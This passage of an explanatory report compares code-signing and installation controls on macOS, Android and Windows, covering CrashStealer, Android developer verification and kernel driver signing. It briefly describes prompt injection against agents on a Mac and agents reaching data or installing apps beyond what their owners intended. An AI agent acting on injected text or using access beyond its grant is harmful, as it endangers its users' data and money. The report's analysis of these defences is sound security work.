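3. The script downloaded the malware itself and copied it into a hidden folder, with the name and icon of Apple's own crash reporter.
4. The malware asked for the user's password in an imitation of a system window. It then copied saved passwords and data from about 80 cryptocurrency wallet extensions.

The installer that had Apple's notarization ticket did not contain the harmful code. MacRumors' *CrashStealer Malware Impersonates Apple Tool to Steal Mac Passwords and Crypto* (2026) suggests that the attackers were targeting particular people, because the download site required a PIN. Apple revoked the developer's credentials after Jamf reported them, which disabled this installer but could not recover the passwords already stolen. Similarly, scanning an AI agent's initial file does not check the skills and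 tools it fetches after installation.

Gatekeeper also exempts software built on the Mac itself. Researchers pointed out this gap in July 2026, and Apple seemed unconcerned, according to *Experts claim to have found more weaknesses in Apple's Gatekeeper tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Programmers constantly build and test unfinished programs, so sending each one to Apple first would be impractical. The exemption also covers programs that a coding agent builds on the Mac.

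Some attackers avoid Gatekeeper by persuading people to paste commands into Terminal, the Mac's window for text commands. Particle.news' *Apple Explains Why macOS 26.4 Blocks Pasted Terminal Commands* describes a check that macOS 26.4 added for this. If someone who rarely uses Terminal pastes a suspicious command from a website or chat, macOS blocks it but offers a "Paste Anyway" button. It offers no such button for known malware. Apple has thus begun to decide whether to allow an override based on how strong its evidence is, which seems more sensible than treating every unfamiliar program alike.

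### Limiting what an agent on a Mac can reach

Once a program is running, macOS limits it through permissions. An agent that manages files or answers mail often asks for Full Disk Access, which gives it access to almost all of the user's data. In September 2026 the columnist Jason Aten noticed that the Mac app for Meta's agent, Muse, could read his messages, although he thought he had refused it access. Meta replied that he must have agreed, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. The following month, Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways users did not fully understand, and that more autonomous agents would increase the risk.

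Apple responded in macOS 27.3, which was still in testing in November. On the screen for granting Full Disk Access, Apple now explains that an app will be able to read, change, delete and export all the user's data. Apple has also split the broad permission that let apps control other apps, so a user can allow an agent to work with Mail but not Messages. According to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, users can make an app ask permission each time, and a menu bar icon shows when one app is controlling another.

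These limits apply to signed and unsigned agents alike, so they are more useful against an unvetted agent than another signature check would be. But they depend on what the user agrees to, and they don't stop prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as an email, leads it to take harmful actions within the access it already has.

Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that the new rules apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has full access keeps it until the user revokes it. Some testers were annoyed that they could not dismiss the new icon, especially for apps they had already approved. Apple has loosened other warnings in response to similar fatigue. Six Colors (2026) notes that macOS now shows fewer security warnings during the first 24 hours on a new Mac, when people are installing many programs.

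### Allow and deny lists in macOS 27

Companies may not want employees to make these decisions, and macOS 27 lets administrators set their own lists of what may run. According to Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, the feature works only on supervised Macs, meaning those that an organisation manages. The lists cover command-line tools as well as apps, and the Mac shows the user an alert when it blocks an app. iPhones with iOS 27 have similar lists for apps.

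Apple's technical reference *AppSettings* requires every allowlist entry to contain a code hash or a team identifier. The administrator decides how precisely each entry identifies a program, and that choice affects how much work the list takes and how much software it allows.

| Allowlist entry | What it permits | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Code hash | One exact build of a program | The administrator must add a new entry after every update |
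| Team identifier | Everything that one developer signs | If the developer releases an AI agent, it runs without further approval |
| Team identifier and signing identifier | One named program from one developer | Updates run, but the developer's other programs do not |

A signing identifier is a name that the developer chooses, such as "com.example.app". Apple accepts an identifier by itself on a denylist but not on an allowlist. CrashStealer copied the identifier of Apple's crash reporter, so an allowlist that relied on identifiers alone could have let it run.

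If a program is on both lists, the denylist takes precedence. An Apple engineer confirmed this in the forum thread *New app.settings configuration* and added that the Mac also terminates denied programs that are already running when the rule takes effect. An administrator can therefore stop a dangerous agent on every supervised Mac without waiting for employees to restart.

The lists have few exemptions for older software, but macOS always permits most programs that are part of the operating system, including shells, which run commands from text files. So an agent written as a shell script doesn't need its own entry on the list. Neither does an agent that runs in Node.js, if the administrator has allowed Node.js for the company's programmers.

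North Pole Security's *News from the North Pole* argues that a company's Macs need "more than a list". The firm has an interest in this claim because it develops Santa, a rival tool for blocking programs, and sells Workshop, a security platform that works with Santa. But Apple's matching criteria support the claim, since they cover only which program starts, not the instructions given to it. Santa can also examine those instructions, and North Pole has published rules that use them against the agent OpenClaw.

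macOS 27 also brings attestation to Mac apps, through a service called App Attest. A bank's server, for example, can ask for proof that a request came from the bank's genuine app, backed by a key in the Mac's security hardware. That would expose an agent that imitates the app. It would not expose one that has permission to control the genuine app and clicks its buttons, because the request would still come from the right program.

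### The dispute over the owner's choice

Apple defends the iPhone's stricter policy by arguing that users can't be talked into overriding the signing check if there is no override. Malware makers on the Mac put instructions for the old override into their installers, which supports this argument. Like Microsoft, Apple also counts on identity checks to deter malicious developers. The CrashStealer malware weakens this second argument, because its makers used a developer certificate even though it was in somebody's name.

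Critics reply that the owner of a phone should be able to decide what runs on it. One commenter on the blog post about vibe coding calls small personal programs the best use of the technology and accuses Apple of obstructing them to protect its revenue. The post also cites a report that Apple could lose income if people generate apps that bypass its store. Apple denies singling out vibe coding apps, but it takes a share of App Store sales, so it has a financial interest in the rule whatever its motive.

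An iPhone's owner still has some ways to run software from outside the App Store. In its guidelines, Apple suggests using Xcode, its free programming software, to install a personal app on one's own device, and recommends the web for anything that doesn't suit the store. Another commenter points out that Lovable, a vibe coding service, still works on an iPhone as a website. But Xcode runs only on a Mac, and a web page can't use many of the functions that make an agent useful on a phone.

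The security argument justifies making an override slow and hard to use under a scammer's direction, but it does not justify denying one to an informed owner, particularly for a program the owner wrote. Apple has never offered such an override on the iPhone, while Google's new rules for Android let users install apps from unverified developers after a 24-hour wait.

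## Android's developer verification: an identity check with a 24-hour override

Android has long allowed sideloading, which means installing apps from outside the device's official store. Every sideloaded app had a signature, but its developer could create the signing key themselves and stay anonymous. Since September 30, 2026, Google has been phasing in a rule that each key must belong to a registered person or organisation. Phone owners can still install apps from unregistered developers, usually after waiting a day.

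### From a self-made key to a registered name

A developer distributes an Android app as a file called an APK and signs it with a private key they generate. No certification authority confirms the developer's identity, because the signature is only meant for checking updates. According to Google's *App updates*, every app has a unique package name, such as com.example.myapp. A phone accepts an update only if it has the installed app's package name and either the same signing certificate or proof, signed with the old key, that a new key may replace it.

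This stops a stranger from replacing someone's banking app with a fake update, but the stranger can still publish a new app under a new name with a new key, and publish another each time Google takes one down.

Developer verification links an app's package name and signing key to an identity. Developers who distribute apps only outside Google Play must open an account, prove who they are and register each package name, according to Google's guide *Android developer verification*. The required information includes a legal name, an address, a phone number and a government-issued identity document, according to TechRepublic's *Google to Require Identity Verification for Android App Developers*. Organisations also need a business number from Dun & Bradstreet, which can take up to 28 days to arrive. A full account costs $25.

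To register a package name, the developer copies a short code tied to their account, puts it in an APK with that package name, signs the file with the app's private key and uploads it. The signature proves that the developer has the key without revealing it. A developer who has lost the key cannot register the app this way.

Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares the rule to an airport ID check, which confirms a traveller's identity but is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app's contents. The comparison is fair, except that a developer shows identification once and can then release any number of versions signed with the same key, while a traveller shows it before every flight. Play Protect, Google's scanner, still checks apps from every source for malware.

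### Installing a registered app and an unregistered one

Suppose a volunteer writes a bus timetable app and offers the APK on a website, and the new rule already covers direct downloads. When a user downloads the file and taps it, a system service called Android Developer Verifier checks whether a verified developer has registered the app. If so, the installation proceeds as it would have before the rule.

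If the volunteer has not registered, the phone blocks the normal installation. The user can then install the app from a computer or go through what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, and Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, describe its steps:

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, then switches on "Allow apps from unverified developers".
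2. The user authenticates and confirms that nobody is pressuring them to make the change.
3. The user restarts the phone, which cuts off any phone call or remote-access session.
4. The user waits 24 hours.
5. The user returns to the setting, confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and allows unregistered apps either for seven days or indefinitely.
6. The user installs the timetable app. The phone still warns that the developer is unverified, but the user can tap "Install anyway".

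The user needs to complete the setup only once if they choose the indefinite option. They can turn developer mode off afterwards, which matters because some banking apps do not run while it is on.

### What the day's wait can prevent

The advanced flow is meant to stop fraud in which a caller pressures the victim into installing an app. The caller claims, for example, that criminals are emptying the victim's bank account and that a special app will protect it, then stays on the line and persuades the victim to ignore each warning. Forsythe, who is in charge of Android app safety at Google, says the flow should give victims the time and space to break free of that pressure. The restart ends the call, and during the next 24 hours the victim can phone the bank or talk to a relative.

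The 24-hour wait is a better defence than another warning, because a caller can explain a warning away. On a Mac, a scammer can guide someone through the override in a single conversation. But the wait works best against scams that depend on rushing the victim. A scammer who has spent weeks posing as a friend or investment adviser can easily call back the next day.

The protection also weakens after the owner first uses the override. An owner who chose "indefinitely" for the timetable app has allowed unregistered apps in general, so a later scammer has to get past only the final warning. The seven-day option limits that exposure, but the owner has to wait again to install unregistered apps after it expires.

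Forsythe cites a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in which 57% of adults reported experiencing a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. Those figures show that scams are a serious problem, but they cover scams in general and do not measure how many victims installed a malicious app, or how many would have changed their minds within a day.

### A first phase that left direct downloads alone

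Google announced the rule in August 2025 and opened registration to all developers in March 2026. It originally planned to apply the rule from September 2026 to every app installed on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Certified devices, meaning those that ship with Google's services, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a figure from the open-source app store F-Droid cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

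By June, Google had narrowed the first phase to seven stores: Google Play and those run by Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Transsion. When enforcement began on September 30, unregistered apps from websites or any other store still installed as before. Google Play had required developers to verify their identity since 2023, according to Wombatech's *Google will require developer verification for Android apps outside the Play Store* (2025). The first phase therefore changed little in the largest store and nothing for direct downloads, where Google says the malware problem is much worse.

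Google's *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027*, a November 2026 post that Simons quotes, announces that the next phase, a worldwide rollout, will start in January 2027. It will begin with the same seven distributors and expand to all installation sources on certified devices "over several months".

Reports disagree about what happens on March 1, 2027. UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*, citing Ars Technica, says Google expects the system to be fully operational by then. Root.cz's *Google bude vyžadovat registraci vývojářů Androidu od ledna 2027* gives it as the date by which developers should have registered. For a developer who offers an app on a website, the advice is the same either way.

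The rule also covers older phones. Google's *Frequently asked questions* says it applies to certified devices with Android 7 or later, although *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* gives Android 8 as the minimum. Google delivers the check through Google Play services, which it updates directly, so it can avoid much of the trouble that manufacturers' firmware caused Microsoft with Secure Boot.

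### Apps and devices that the rule exempts

Google offers several ways to install an app without full registration, and they place the burden on different people.

| Route | Whom it suits | What Google checks | Limit or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced flow | Owners who want unregistered apps | Nothing about the developer | A 24-hour wait, then seven days or indefinite use |
| Installation from a computer | Programmers and experienced users | Nothing about the developer | No wait, but it requires a computer |
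| Limited distribution account | Students, teachers and hobbyists | No government ID | 50 devices, by invitation |
| Company store on managed devices | Employees | Nothing, because the company's administrator is supposed to vet the app | Only devices that the company manages |

The second route uses Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that sends commands from a computer to a phone, typically over a cable. Programmers use it to test unfinished apps. Google also lets people use it to install modified apps on their own phones, so an owner who writes an app for personal use can install it without an identity check or a 24-hour wait. To exploit ADB, a scammer would have to talk the victim through setting up a computer as well as a phone.

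Limited distribution accounts, which became available in August 2026, are free and let the holder share any number of apps with a small group. Google first capped the group at 20 devices and has since raised the cap to 50 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). That is enough for a school class or a circle of friends but far too few for mass fraud. The cap would be less of an obstacle to someone targeting a few specific people, although each of them would have to accept an invitation.

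Google also doesn't run the check on phones physically located in countries under comprehensive sanctions. US law forbids Google to do business with people in those countries, so developers there cannot verify their identity. They can still distribute apps to local users, but users elsewhere have to install them as unregistered apps.

Apps already on a phone are only partly exempt from the verification requirement. Google's help page says that unregistered apps will be unavailable for "new installation" and does not mention removing existing copies. But an update counts as an installation. If the owner has not enabled the advanced flow, or has let a seven-day permission lapse, updates to unregistered apps fail unless the owner installs them through ADB.

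The current rule can leave people with known vulnerabilities in apps they installed before it took effect. If an unregistered password manager has a serious flaw and its developer releases a fix, existing users keep the flawed version and can't install the fix in the usual way. Google could have let existing apps receive updates signed with the same key, since the older signature rule already shows that such updates come from the same source. But that would have reduced the pressure on developers to register and allowed an anonymous developer to release a malicious update.

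Developers on Google Play face a harsher penalty for ignoring the requirement. Google's *Play policies* says that unregistered apps may be removed from the store worldwide, not just in the first four countries.

### Two figures that Google relies on

Google's main evidence compares malware from sideloaded sources with malware on Google Play. In March 2026, *Android developer verification* (2026) reported that a recent analysis had found over 90 times more from sideloaded sources. In August 2025, Google had put the figure at over 50 times for apps sideloaded from the internet.

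Google did not explain in the announcements how it calculated either number. It might have compared the number of distinct malicious apps, the number of times they were installed, or the share of installations that were malicious, and these measures could give very different ratios. The figure might have risen because malware became more common outside the store, or because Google counted more sources or improved its detection.

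Even if the ratio of 90 to 1 were measured perfectly, it would not show that identity checks cause the difference. Google Play requires developers to verify their identity, but also to pay a fee and agree to its policies. Criminals also choose where to publish. If Google Play rejects an app because it steals passwords, its author will offer it somewhere else, which raises the ratio even if the identity check deterred nobody.

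Google's announcements do not compare malware on Google Play before and after the store introduced its identity requirement in 2023, or malware in countries with and without the new rule. The first comparison would be more informative, and so would the second once the rule covers direct downloads.

The case for the rule therefore rests mainly on an argument about incentives. Google says that a criminal whose app it takes down can now return quickly under a new name, and that requiring a real identity behind each app makes this harder. That is plausible for cheap scams that need a steady supply of replacement apps. It is less convincing for well-funded groups, because an identity check can make their attacks more expensive without preventing them. Fox Tempest, which sold fraudulent signatures for Windows malware, very likely passed Microsoft's identity checks with stolen identities, and its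 customers paid thousands of dollars for the signatures.

Google also says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide, which suggests that few people will ever see the block. But the figure counts installs, so one popular messaging app can outweigh thousands of small ones. Google also registered 99% of Play apps automatically, so the total gives little information about developers who work outside Play.

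Google had been more specific in June, when *Android developer verification* (2026) said that registered apps covered nearly all installs on Google Play but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere. Both statements can be true. Suppose that, of 1,000 installs, 960 are from Google Play, all of registered apps, and 40 are from elsewhere, including 32 of registered apps. Registered apps then account for 99.2% of all installs, although a fifth of the installs from elsewhere are of unregistered apps.

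Google's June statement implies that the total behind the 99% figure includes installs from Google Play. If so, a report from Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026), is wrong to attribute the figure to millions of apps from outside Google Play.

### Why F-Droid says it cannot comply

The remaining unregistered apps include much of the software on F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source apps. F-Droid reviews an app's public source code, compiles it and signs the result with its own key, according to It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*. Users can then install an app built from that public code without relying on a file from the developer.

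Google's rule assumes that the person who writes an app also controls its signing key and is willing to be identified. On F-Droid, the author may be an anonymous volunteer, and the store holds the key. F-Droid won't make contributors register. It also won't claim their package names itself, because that would give it a form of exclusive ownership over other people's apps. In TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*, F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux calls the rule a "choke point" that could end the project in its present form.

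Google has responded with a separate guide for registering apps from open-source stores. Its system accepts several signing keys for one package name and lets developers authorise a store to handle registrations for them. If a package name is already in use, a second developer can ask to register it after an additional review. These provisions could work for an app whose author is active and willing to show identification, if F-Droid helps prove ownership of its key. They don't help an author who wants to stay anonymous, or users of an app whose author no longer answers messages.

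For those cases, Google points to the advanced flow. An F-Droid user who completes it once and chooses the indefinite option can continue to install and update unregistered apps. The store can therefore technically survive the rule, but new users will have to wait a day before they can install its unregistered apps. Mehta (2026) reports in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that F-Droid announced a completely rewritten version of its app in September 2026 and remains one of the rule's most prominent critics.

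### The Keep Android Open campaign

The Keep Android Open campaign objects more broadly, arguing that people bought their phones on the understanding that they could install what they liked, and that Google is now changing the terms on devices they already own. It advises developers not to register. A petition it promotes had more than 318,500 signatures by late November 2026, according to Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans*.

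The campaign exaggerates when it claims on its website that Google will block every app from an unregistered developer on every device, with "no opt-out", since the same site describes the advanced flow. The campaign divides the flow into nine steps and argues that Google designed it so that almost nobody would finish. Google replies that Android remains open and that most people will never need the flow because the apps they want are registered.

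The campaign's stronger argument is that Google controls the override. The advanced flow runs through Google Play services, so Google can tighten or withdraw it without releasing a new version of Android or asking the device's owner. Google has promised that sideloading is "not going anywhere", but it could change that policy. So far, public pressure has made the policy more lenient. In an earlier version of its guide, Google simply told developers that users would be unable to install unregistered apps. It later described the advanced flow as a response to power users, and it has since raised the device cap for hobbyists.

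Anonymity is the hardest point to settle. Keep Android Open says malware authors can register while dissidents often can't. Someone who writes an app for protesters may have good reason not to give Google a passport. Google replies that it uses the information only to verify identities and register apps, and that it will handle government requests for data as it always has. TechRepublic notes that app users will not see the personal details of developers who register outside Google Play. But a developer who fears a government needs assurance that no record exists, which Google's procedure for government requests does not provide.

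Such a developer can use a limited account for up to 50 devices or ask users to complete the advanced flow. These options can work for a small group that trusts the developer, but they are little help when thousands of people need an app the same day, for instance during an internet shutdown.

The case for the Android rule would be stronger if Google published evidence that identity checks reduce malware and if the override did not depend on a component Google can change at will.

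### AI agents from registered and unregistered developers

Developer verification treats an AI agent like any other app. Suppose a start-up registers with Google and offers an agent on its website that reads messages and pays bills. The agent installs without a warning about its developer. If it turns out to steal money, Google knows whom to pursue and can make it harder for the same people to distribute apps again.

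Google says verification collects no information about an app's content or functions, so it learns nothing from the registration about how the agent behaves. The start-up can replace the model on its servers or have the app fetch new skills without triggering a new identity check. A new version of the app also passes if it has the registered package name and key. The identity check has no equivalent of Apple's rule on downloaded code.

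Suppose an anonymous programmer publishes a similar agent on GitHub. The phone blocks the normal installation, which protects someone who was about to install it on impulse or at a scammer's urging. An enthusiast will wait the 24 hours and install it. The unregistered agent can then request the same permissions as the registered one, because the identity check doesn't limit what an app can do once installed.

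Android's advanced flow also allows unregistered apps in general, not just the agent, whereas a Mac owner approves one blocked program at a time. If the phone's owner allowed these apps for only seven days, the agent's app stops receiving updates when that period ends, though the programmer can still change a model that runs on their own servers.

If the owner has connected a phone to a computer and permitted ADB, an agent that can run commands on the computer can use ADB to install unregistered apps on the phone without a wait. This is convenient when a coding agent has built an app that the owner wants to try, but the 24-hour delay does not protect against a harmful agent with the same access.

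Other agents are not subject to the check because they are not installed as Android apps. One may run on a server and communicate through a messaging app the owner already has. Another may be a script run by an interpreter inside a registered app.

On managed devices, employees can install an unregistered agent without the advanced flow if an administrator has put it in the company's own store. Google's justification for this exemption is that the administrator has already vetted the app. For an agent, that vetting would have to include the data it can reach and the skills it can load. Unlike an identity check, an administrator's review can cover both.

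## Windows kernel drivers: how old signatures stayed trusted until 2026

Android's new rule leaves old apps on a phone but can block their updates. Windows placed far fewer limits on old kernel drivers, which are programs that run inside the core of the operating system. Microsoft announced in 2015 that every new kernel driver would need its signature. But Windows kept accepting drivers signed under an older scheme until April 2026, and some PCs still accept them.

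### What a kernel driver can do

A driver is a program that lets Windows work with a device such as a printer or a graphics card. Some backup and security programs also install drivers. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where Windows controls what they can access. A kernel driver runs in kernel mode, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes kernel access as complete access to the system.

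*Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling* (Brandt, 2023) explains how attackers used that access in cases that the security company Sophos investigated. The attackers, who already had administrator rights, installed a driver that loaded before the security software during startup and then kept that software from working.

An AI agent with administrator rights can also install a driver. The rules for drivers do not cover the agent itself if it is an ordinary program, but a malicious driver could remove any limits Windows had placed on the agent.

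Even a driver written in good faith can damage a system if it contains a mistake. For these reasons, 64-bit versions of Windows have required signatures on kernel drivers since Windows Vista, although they let many ordinary programs run unsigned. Stricter rules are hard to introduce because so many companies write drivers. Microsoft's *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026) reports thousands of partners and tens of thousands of driver families in active use.

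### Two ways to sign a driver

Microsoft introduced its cross-signing program in the early 2000s. A driver maker bought a certificate from an outside certification authority. Microsoft had given that authority a cross-certificate, which linked the authority's certificates to a Microsoft root that the Windows kernel trusted. The driver maker then signed its driver with its own private key and shipped it without having to show it to Microsoft.

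*Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of the 2026 change, describes the weaknesses of this arrangement. The authorities checked companies with varying care, and nobody vouched for the security of the code. Every company also had to protect its own signing key, and some keys were stolen.

Microsoft's own route is the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP), in which Microsoft holds the signing key:

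1. The company registers with Microsoft, using an extended validation certificate to prove its identity.
2. It runs Microsoft's laboratory tests, which check that the driver works with Windows and the hardware.
3. It submits the driver with the test results, and Microsoft scans the driver for malware.
4. If the driver passes, Microsoft signs it.

The company must get a new signature from Microsoft every time it rebuilds the driver, according to Microsoft's *Deprecation of software publisher certificates and commercial release certificates*. Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* also describes attestation signing, a procedure that skips the laboratory tests.

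The two programs differ most when somebody steals a company's key. Under cross-signing, the thief could sign any number of drivers on his own computer. Under WHCP, he can use the key only to pose as the company, and must still send each driver to Microsoft, which gets a chance to notice.

Microsoft sometimes signs malicious drivers without noticing. Sophos found 133 malicious drivers, 100 of which Microsoft had signed through WHCP. Another 17 were signed with other companies' certificates, and 16 were unsigned. Of the 100 that Microsoft signed, 68 were built to disable security software, and the other 32 were rootkits, which hide on an infected computer. Most of the rootkits Sophos found could monitor network traffic.

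Brandt suggests that so many drivers got through because their makers wrote one driver and ran it through tools that conceal a program's code, which in some cases produced dozens of variants to submit for signing. Most legitimate drivers do not conceal their code this way, so the concealment could have been a warning.

These figures show that a driver with Microsoft's own signature can be malware. They aren't evidence that WHCP is worse than cross-signing, because Sophos was following up a particular group of attacks, not sampling malicious drivers at random. Microsoft put the drivers on a revocation list called Driver.STL, which it updates through Windows Update. According to Microsoft, nobody can turn the list off or remove it from a PC.

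### The 2016 rule and its exemptions

The requirement for Microsoft's signature was meant to start with Windows 10 in 2015. Because of technical problems and driver makers who were not ready, Windows did not enforce it, and Microsoft (2016) conceded that it had "remained only a policy statement". Enforcement began in 2016 with Windows 10 version 1607, but cross-signed drivers could still load in any of three situations:

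- The owner had upgraded the PC from an earlier version of Windows.
- Secure Boot was off.
- The driver's certificate dated from before July 29, 2015, the day Microsoft released Windows 10.

The exemption for upgraded PCs meant that two identical laptops could treat the same file differently. Suppose a company bought a certificate in early 2016 and used it to sign a new driver that autumn. A laptop upgraded from Windows 8.1 would load the driver, while one with a fresh copy of version 1607 and Secure Boot on would block it. Windows also loaded start-up drivers that broke the signing rule, because blocking one could prevent the PC from starting. A compatibility tool removed these drivers afterwards.

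The exemption for upgraded PCs would have mattered less each year as people replaced them. The exemption for old certificates had no end date and applied to new PCs too, even with Secure Boot on. Microsoft created it so that existing drivers would keep working without a new signature. That was a reasonable aim, because people should not lose the use of a printer when its manufacturer stops updating the software.

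But the exemption depended on the age of the certificate, not the driver. A company with a certificate from June 2015 that was valid until 2018 could write a driver in 2017, sign it with that certificate and have Windows accept it. After the certificate expired, only the recorded signing date distinguished an old driver from a new one.

### How attackers used old certificates

In July 2023, Cisco Talos reported that attackers had been signing new malicious drivers with old certificates and falsifying the signing dates. Windows treated the drivers as old software and loaded them. Talos had seen several groups use the method to deploy thousands of malicious drivers without having to submit them to Microsoft. One of the drivers, RedDriver, hijacked web browsers. Makers of game cheats used the same method, and someone used it to get a pirated copy of a commercial program past Windows' checks.

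The attackers needed the old certificates' private keys, which were easy to find. One file on GitHub contained more than a dozen certificates with their keys and passwords. Some came from the 2015 data leak at Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software.

Talos's "thousands" refers to driver files, not infected computers. The people behind the drivers Sophos reported could turn one driver into dozens of variants, so there may have been far fewer separate attacks. Even so, attackers regularly used the method, which had been publicly known for years.

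Microsoft responded by blocking every certificate that Talos had discussed, but it left the exemption in place. Another certificate from before the cut-off could still work if its key had leaked without Talos or Microsoft knowing. Microsoft's list of dangerous boot managers had the same weakness.

By then the cross-signing program had been over for two years. Most of the cross-certificates expired in July 2021, and companies could no longer use them to sign new drivers. But drivers timestamped before the expiry kept working, so a driver with a false date could also get around the end of the program.

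### The April 2026 policy

Microsoft withdrew its general trust in cross-signed drivers in April 2026, two years and nine months after Talos's report. When in force, the new Windows Driver Policy blocks kernel drivers by default and allows only those that Microsoft has signed through WHCP and those on an allowlist of reputable cross-signed drivers. It covers Windows 11 version 24H2 and later and Windows Server 2025 and later, but not Windows 10.

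The allowlist still exempts some old drivers, but no longer just because their certificates are old. Microsoft chose the entries using two years of data from Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, covering billions of driver loads. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* says the list contains both specific drivers and publishers. A malicious driver with a leaked certificate and a false date should therefore fail to load, unless the publisher whose key leaked is on the list.

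Microsoft describes the listed drivers as widely used and reputable. Selecting for wide use makes sense if the aim is to avoid disruption, but it disadvantages owners of rare equipment. A harmless driver for a laboratory instrument with 200 users is less likely to be on the list than one for a popular printer. Techzine's *Microsoft is blocking legacy Windows drivers* notes that some older hardware may stop working, especially if its manufacturer no longer issues updates. Microsoft tells owners to ask the manufacturer for a WHCP-signed version, but they can't do that if the manufacturer has closed.

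Each PC starts in evaluation mode, in which Windows records any driver that would fail the policy but still loads it. Windows begins enforcing the policy after 100 hours of active use and at least three restarts, or two on a server. If a driver that would fail loads during that time, both counts return to zero. Once enforcement begins, it continues through restarts.

An office PC used for eight hours every day reaches 100 hours after 12.5 days. If its owner has an old scanner whose driver is not on the allowlist, the result depends on how often the driver loads. The table assumes that the PC gets its three restarts in time, and includes a server for comparison.

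| Computer | Old driver that is not on the allowlist | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Office PC, 8 hours a day | None | Enforcement begins after 12.5 days |
| Office PC, 8 hours a day | Loads every tenth day | The count never gets past about 80 hours, so the PC stays in evaluation indefinitely |
| Office PC, 8 hours a day | Loads every twentieth day | Enforcement begins between two uses, and Windows blocks the driver the next time |
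| Server that is always on and restarts once a month | None | It reaches 100 hours in just over four days but has to wait for its second restart |

Waxman says evaluation mode protects people who use old drivers for legitimate but infrequent tasks, but it does so only if those tasks come up often enough. For example, a scanner that keeps working for someone who scans documents every ten days stops working for someone who scans them every twenty.

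### Why some PCs never reach enforcement

Many drivers load every time the PC starts. If one of them is an old driver that fails the policy, each restart resets both counters to zero, and the PC never reaches three restarts without a violation. A single forgotten program with such a driver can keep a PC in evaluation mode for as long as it stays installed.

In that mode, Windows allows every cross-signed driver, not just the one that caused the delay. Suppose a dental practice depends on an old X-ray sensor whose driver is harmless but not on the allowlist. Because that driver keeps the PC in evaluation mode, the policy also won't stop a malicious driver that an attacker signs with a leaked certificate.

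A PC that was infected before April 2026 may be in the same position. If its malicious driver has an old signature and loads at every start, Windows records the violation, loads the driver and starts counting again. The policy therefore protects PCs that had no old drivers more than those with ageing equipment or an existing infection. Security software and the Driver.STL revocation list still work in evaluation mode, but they help only if they recognise the malicious driver or its certificate.

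Microsoft could have reduced this problem by having each PC record the old drivers it loaded during evaluation and block any other old drivers afterwards. The dental practice could then keep using its sensor and would be protected against new malicious drivers. A PC that was already infected would keep its malware, as it does now.

Neither Waxman's announcement nor Microsoft's support page gives the number of PCs that have reached enforcement, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the stuck machines are a small or large share. Microsoft should have some idea of the number, because it receives diagnostic data when an enforcing PC blocks a driver.

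Administrators can run a command to see which mode a PC is in, and the Windows event log records each driver that would fail and the program that tried to load it. A company can use this information to find PCs stuck in evaluation, then update or remove the drivers responsible. It can also apply its own stricter policy without waiting for evaluation to end. Few home users are likely to run the command. Resetting or reinstalling Windows restarts the evaluation.

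Microsoft has reasons to be cautious about blocking drivers. Its *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* describes a separate measure, a denylist of drivers with known flaws, which also covers Windows 10. The denylist blocked a driver that certain backup programs use, and those programs could then fail to open their own disk images.

Another old driver caused a worse problem, making some PCs unusable after Windows updates, though the driver policy was not the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 lockouts being caused by legacy optical disc driver, says Microsoft* reports that updates released since October clash with a driver for burning CDs and DVDs. The driver came with programs such as Adobe Photoshop Elements 9, so people may still have it years after they last burned a disc. On PCs with virtualization-based security turned on, the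 clash can make Windows restart repeatedly or stop at its logo.

This justifies testing before enforcement, but not indefinitely, because Microsoft could warn the owner of a PC stuck in evaluation, name the driver and set a deadline.

### Two ways around the policy

Companies can make the kernel accept drivers that Microsoft has never signed. Microsoft intends this for drivers that a company wrote for internal use, or that are too confidential to submit to Microsoft. A company's application control policy can normally only narrow what the kernel accepts, but it can also allow more drivers if someone who holds one of the PC's own Secure Boot keys signs it.

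Microsoft's *Custom kernel signers* sets out the procedure, which is laborious:

1. The administrator adds the company's key to the Secure Boot keys in the PC's firmware. If the company does not hold the Platform Key, this requires turning Secure Boot off first, or having the manufacturer install the key at the factory.
2. The administrator writes a policy that lists the certificates or individual drivers to accept, and signs it with a certificate that chains to the company's key.
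3. The administrator copies the policy to the PC and resets Windows, because the feature cannot be turned on in an installation that is already in use.
4. If the standard driver policy is active, the administrator removes it, since it would otherwise continue to block the company's drivers.

Microsoft says the process is intentionally "high-friction" to prevent misuse on consumer devices. The feature is not available on Windows Home. If someone removes the signed policy without a valid replacement, Windows does not start until a person intervenes in the firmware menu.

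A company could in principle use this route to approve an old third-party driver, but few would go to so much trouble for one scanner. The company would also have to keep its signing key safe, which driver makers often failed to do under cross-signing. A thief who got the key could sign malicious drivers that the company's PCs would accept. Unlike a leaked cross-signing key, the company's key would not work on anyone else's PCs.

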